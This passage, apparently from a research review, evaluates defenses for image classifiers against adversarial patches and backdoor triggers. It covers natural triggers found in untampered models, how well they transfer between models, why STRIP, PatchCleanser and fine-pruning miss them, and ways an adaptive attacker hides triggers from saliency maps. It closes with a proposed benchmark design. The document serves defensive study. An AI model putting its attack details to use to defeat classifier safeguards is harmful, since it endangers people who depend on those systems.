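The first term falls as more images receive the target label. The second penalises large triggers, with β as the size limit, b greater than 1, and λ and k controlling the strength of the penalty. If b were 10, the penalty would be about a thousand times smaller at half the limit than at the limit, and about a thousand times larger at twice the limit. It therefore barely restricts the search among small triggers but strongly steers it away from triggers above the limit.

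Tao and colleagues used 300 images for each ImageNet model and 100 for each CIFAR-10 model. They counted a result only if the trigger was no larger than the one in the corresponding planted attack.

One of their examples is a standard VGG16 network from the official website of the PyTorch software library. A trigger of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made the network assign the target label to 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Nobody had prepared the network to respond to this natural trigger, yet it had only about a fifth of the area of the planted trigger they compared it with, which covered about 48 × 48 pixels in a different model.

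Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best natural patch for each had an attack success rate of 88.3% on average and 75.9% at the lowest. These patches are in effect universal adversarial patches with a chosen target, like the toaster patch from Brown and colleagues.

The attacker may not need the exact model. Tao and colleagues trained three models, each on a different random 80% of the same data, and searched each model for a trigger that makes it classify images of one particular class as another. Each trigger still worked on 80.9% to 96.3% of images when applied to the other two models. They conclude that natural triggers come mainly from the data. Architecture also matters, since triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer.

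Natural triggers strengthen the case for a common defense, because they reduce the protection that a reliable supplier provides. Even if nobody has tampered with the model, someone may be able to print a small sticker that makes it give the same wrong label for most pictures. But natural triggers also show why some backdoor defenses can't protect against both patches and backdoor triggers.

STRIP, a detector for triggered images, blends the suspect image with many clean ones and checks whether the label stays unusually stable. Tao and colleagues set it to wrongly reject 1% of clean images and tested it on natural patches that work on every class. On 16 of 20 ImageNet models, it missed at least 20% of the attacked images. They argue that a planted trigger survives blending because it introduces a foreign feature, whereas a natural trigger uses features the model learned from ordinary pictures,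 so blending mixes them with similar features from the other images.

### What the near-zero certificate means

Tao and colleagues also applied PatchCleanser to images with four types of natural trigger. Certified robustness was 0.20% for patches in a fixed position and 0% for patches that change with the image, slight changes across the whole picture, and style changes like those of a photo filter.

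They explain that double masking isn't intended for triggers that are spread out or need a large mask. A mask big enough to hide such a trigger can also hide the object, so the model may fail to recognise even a clean picture. This explanation is convincing for the filters because they change the whole image, so a mask would have to cover all of it to hide the trigger.

It doesn't explain the result for small patches. A 22-pixel square fits under the 64-pixel masks in Xiang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, where their ResNet had a certified accuracy of 53.0%. For every certified image, the theorem guarantees the right label after anyone adds such a square, even if the square is a natural trigger.

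A more likely reason is that the team ran the check on images that already had the triggers. Most pairs of masks leave a small trigger visible, and if the trigger works, the model outputs the attacker's label and the check fails. Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert to avoid this problem.

Suppose PatchCleanser recovers the true label for 60 of 100 triggered stop signs. Certified accuracy on the triggered pictures could still be zero, because certification tests whether the label would stay correct if *another* patch were added. Recovered accuracy, together with certified accuracy on the clean versions of the same pictures, would have been a better measure of how well the defense removes natural triggers.

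### The case for separate defenses

A backdoor attacker may have chosen the model's weights, which matters a lot for a defense that uses heat maps. Patches optimised to look unimportant mostly failed in the tests for *Jujutsu*, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a backdoored model whose heat maps looked normal while the trigger still worked. The tests used different models and methods, so the comparison is rough, but the backdoor attacker clearly had more control.

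Triggers also don't have to look like patches. Abbasi and colleagues list faint patterns blended into the image, changes to its frequencies, ordinary attributes such as glasses, and geometric distortions. If a company protects its model only with masks, a backdoor attacker can use a distortion instead of a patch.

Tao and colleagues looked for distortions, modelled on a backdoor attack called WaNet, that act as natural triggers, meaning they work on models nobody has tampered with. On the CIFAR-10 models, these distortions worked only 31.5% of the time on average. This suggests that distortion attacks depend largely on tampering, so a defense against them is mainly useful against backdoors.

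The owner can also look for a backdoor before using the model. Fine-pruning, a repair method, removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then trains the model a little more. It can remove a planted backdoor without much damage if the backdoor uses neurons that clean images don't need. Tao and colleagues found that it did almost nothing against natural triggers, which they attribute to features the model learned from normal data.

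Model hardening can reduce both types of weakness. It generates new triggers during training and trains the model to label images correctly despite them. On one CIFAR-10 model, hardening against patches lowered the success rate of natural patches from 95.0% to 26.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 91.0%. A newly optimised patch still worked on more than a quarter of images after hardening. Triggers that replace half the picture with half of another one still worked every time.

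Standard adversarial training reduced clean accuracy more. Natural patches still worked more than 70% of the time on ResNet-50 networks trained with mild versions of it. At the strongest setting, the search needed a patch larger than the permitted size, but clean accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for the normal network.

These results favour inspecting and repairing the model in a separate step before use, but a defense is still needed once it is in use. Abbasi and colleagues describe models that seem harmless until a single bit in memory flips after deployment. Inspecting the original weights could miss such a backdoor, but a defense that examines each image might still remove its trigger.

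### Which components can serve for both?

Most arguments for separate defenses are about how to find the attack, while most arguments for a shared defense are about what to do with the image afterwards, so it is more useful to judge each component individually. In the table, "test" marks a result that researchers measured, "proof" marks one that follows from a theorem, and "reasoning" marks one that follows from how the method works.

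| Component | Adversarial patches | Patch triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel scores | Find noisy patches but miss many natural-looking ones (test) | Probably miss plain stickers (reasoning) |
| Saliency maps | Results range from very poor to good, depending on the defense (test) | Find ordinary triggers (test), but may point to the wrong place in a model trained to hide them (reasoning) |
| Transplant tests | Detect patches that work on many images but miss those made for one person (test) | Should detect ordinary triggers and miss those made for one image (reasoning) |
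| Exhaustive masking | Guarantees the label of certified images (proof) | Gives the same guarantee if one mask hides the trigger (proof), but plain double masking recovered few labels on some datasets (test) |
| Inpainting | Restores many labels if the mask is in the right place (test) | Restores many labels under the same condition (test) |

The conclusion about using saliency to mask triggers is partly inferred, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed the heat maps but did not run a masking defense on them. If a heat map looks normal, such a defense would probably cover part of the object and leave the trigger in place.

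Transplant tests, such as those in SentiNet and *Jujutsu*, rely on the attack still working when pasted onto other images. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) avoids this by giving each image its own trigger, designed not to work on other images. If the trigger is moved from a stop sign to a yield sign, the model should still classify the sign as "yield", so the test would miss the trigger.

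Exhaustive masking avoids these problems but needs a classifier that stays accurate on masked images. Training on masked images could help against both attacks, but researchers have measured its benefit only on untampered models.

Inpainting is probably the easiest component to share, because once a mask covers the whole sticker, the network can repaint the area without information about what was underneath. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) introduces DIFFender, which uses one image generator to find and repaint adversarial patches. It compares two denoised versions of the picture, marks where they differ, and extends the mask slightly beyond the patch. It then fills the masked region using a text prompt.

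DIFFender takes longer to repaint a patch than to locate it, so it can save time by repainting only when it detects an attack. In a defense against both patches and triggers, this shortcut would reintroduce the detection problem, because a plain trigger that the first step misses would stay in the image.

Repainting the whole picture needs no mask but works less well. Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure, a diffusion method designed for faint adversarial changes, on backdoored CIFAR-10 models. About 16% of attacks still succeeded, compared with less than 1% for their masked autoencoder.

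### Are published comparisons fair?

Researchers have tested many patch defenses on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the trigger results for Februus and the masked autoencoder come from datasets with at most 170. True labels are harder to recover when there are more classes, so a higher recovered accuracy for triggers doesn't show that triggers are easier to remove.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found similar problems throughout research on backdoor defenses. They reviewed 183 papers, almost all from nine leading conferences on security and AI:

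- Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of papers used the full ImageNet collection.
- About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defense.
- Clean accuracy appeared in about 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences.
- Only about 5% reported how long the defense takes to run.

The team also ran its own tests of 15 defenses, using five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. On ImageNet, only one defense, Metasift, held the attack success rate to about 1% or less and kept clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. The others let many attacks through, ruined clean accuracy or failed to finish.

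Some defenses caused serious damage even without an attack. On CIFAR-100 models with no backdoor, AIBD reduced average clean accuracy to 3.6%. Reporting only attack success could make such a defense look excellent.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defenses by testing each one with its default settings. None of the defenses they tested covers or repaints a suspicious region of the image, and the nine conferences they covered exclude the one where Februus appeared. The review is good evidence of weak testing habits in the field, but its ImageNet results can't be applied directly to masking.

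Tests of a defense against a threat it wasn't designed for need particular care. *Jujutsu* tested Februus on adversarial patches, Sun and colleagues tested double masking on planted triggers, and Tao and colleagues tested double masking on natural triggers. The defense did badly each time, but the set-up may explain part of the failure. Februus used a threshold chosen for triggers, the backdoored models had probably not been trained on masked images, and the check for natural triggers apparently started from attacked images. Abad and colleagues recommend giving every defense the same tuning effort, which would mean adapting a defense to the new threat before judging it.

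### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests a single label-restoring defense against both attacks, including an adaptive version of each, on the same images. A fair test would use two copies of the same network, one trained normally and one with a backdoor. Each copy would classify the same 2,000 labelled photographs in three versions, with the stickers in the same place and at the same size.

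| | No sticker | Optimised patch | Plain sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial patch attack | Harm from covering part of the picture |
| Backdoored model | Clean accuracy | Patch attack on a tampered model | Backdoor attack |

The plain sticker on the untampered model is a control, because a sticker can cause some mistakes even without a backdoor. Testing the optimised patch on the backdoored model would show whether tampering also makes such patches more dangerous or harder to remove.

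Researchers must choose the defense's settings in advance on clean images and use the same settings in all six cases. If they set one threshold for patches and another for triggers, they are testing two defenses, and the operator wouldn't know which one to use.

Each attacker should then be allowed to adapt to the defense. The patch attacker would optimise the patch against the whole defense, including any repainting, and try many positions. The backdoor attacker would train the model against a copy of the defense, for example to hide the trigger from heat maps or make the model react to masks. The backdoored model would still have to reach normal accuracy on clean images. Both attackers should have similar computing budgets, and the main comparison should limit each to one region of the image. A separate test could allow several regions.

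The results should include attack success before and after the defense, recovered accuracy, and clean accuracy for both models. The success rate before the defense matters because triggers usually work more often than patches. A drop to 10% is a large improvement from 99% but a much smaller one from 20%.

The test also needs several independently trained copies of each model. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied noticeably for more than half of the defenses. Anyone running the test should therefore report the spread as well as the average. They should also report the time per image with and without the defense, measured on the same hardware.

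Double masking would take a little over two hours to classify the 12,000 images in the six cases on one graphics card at the average speed Xiang and colleagues measured, or somewhat longer if many images need a second round. Training the models and running the adaptive attacks would take most of the computing time.
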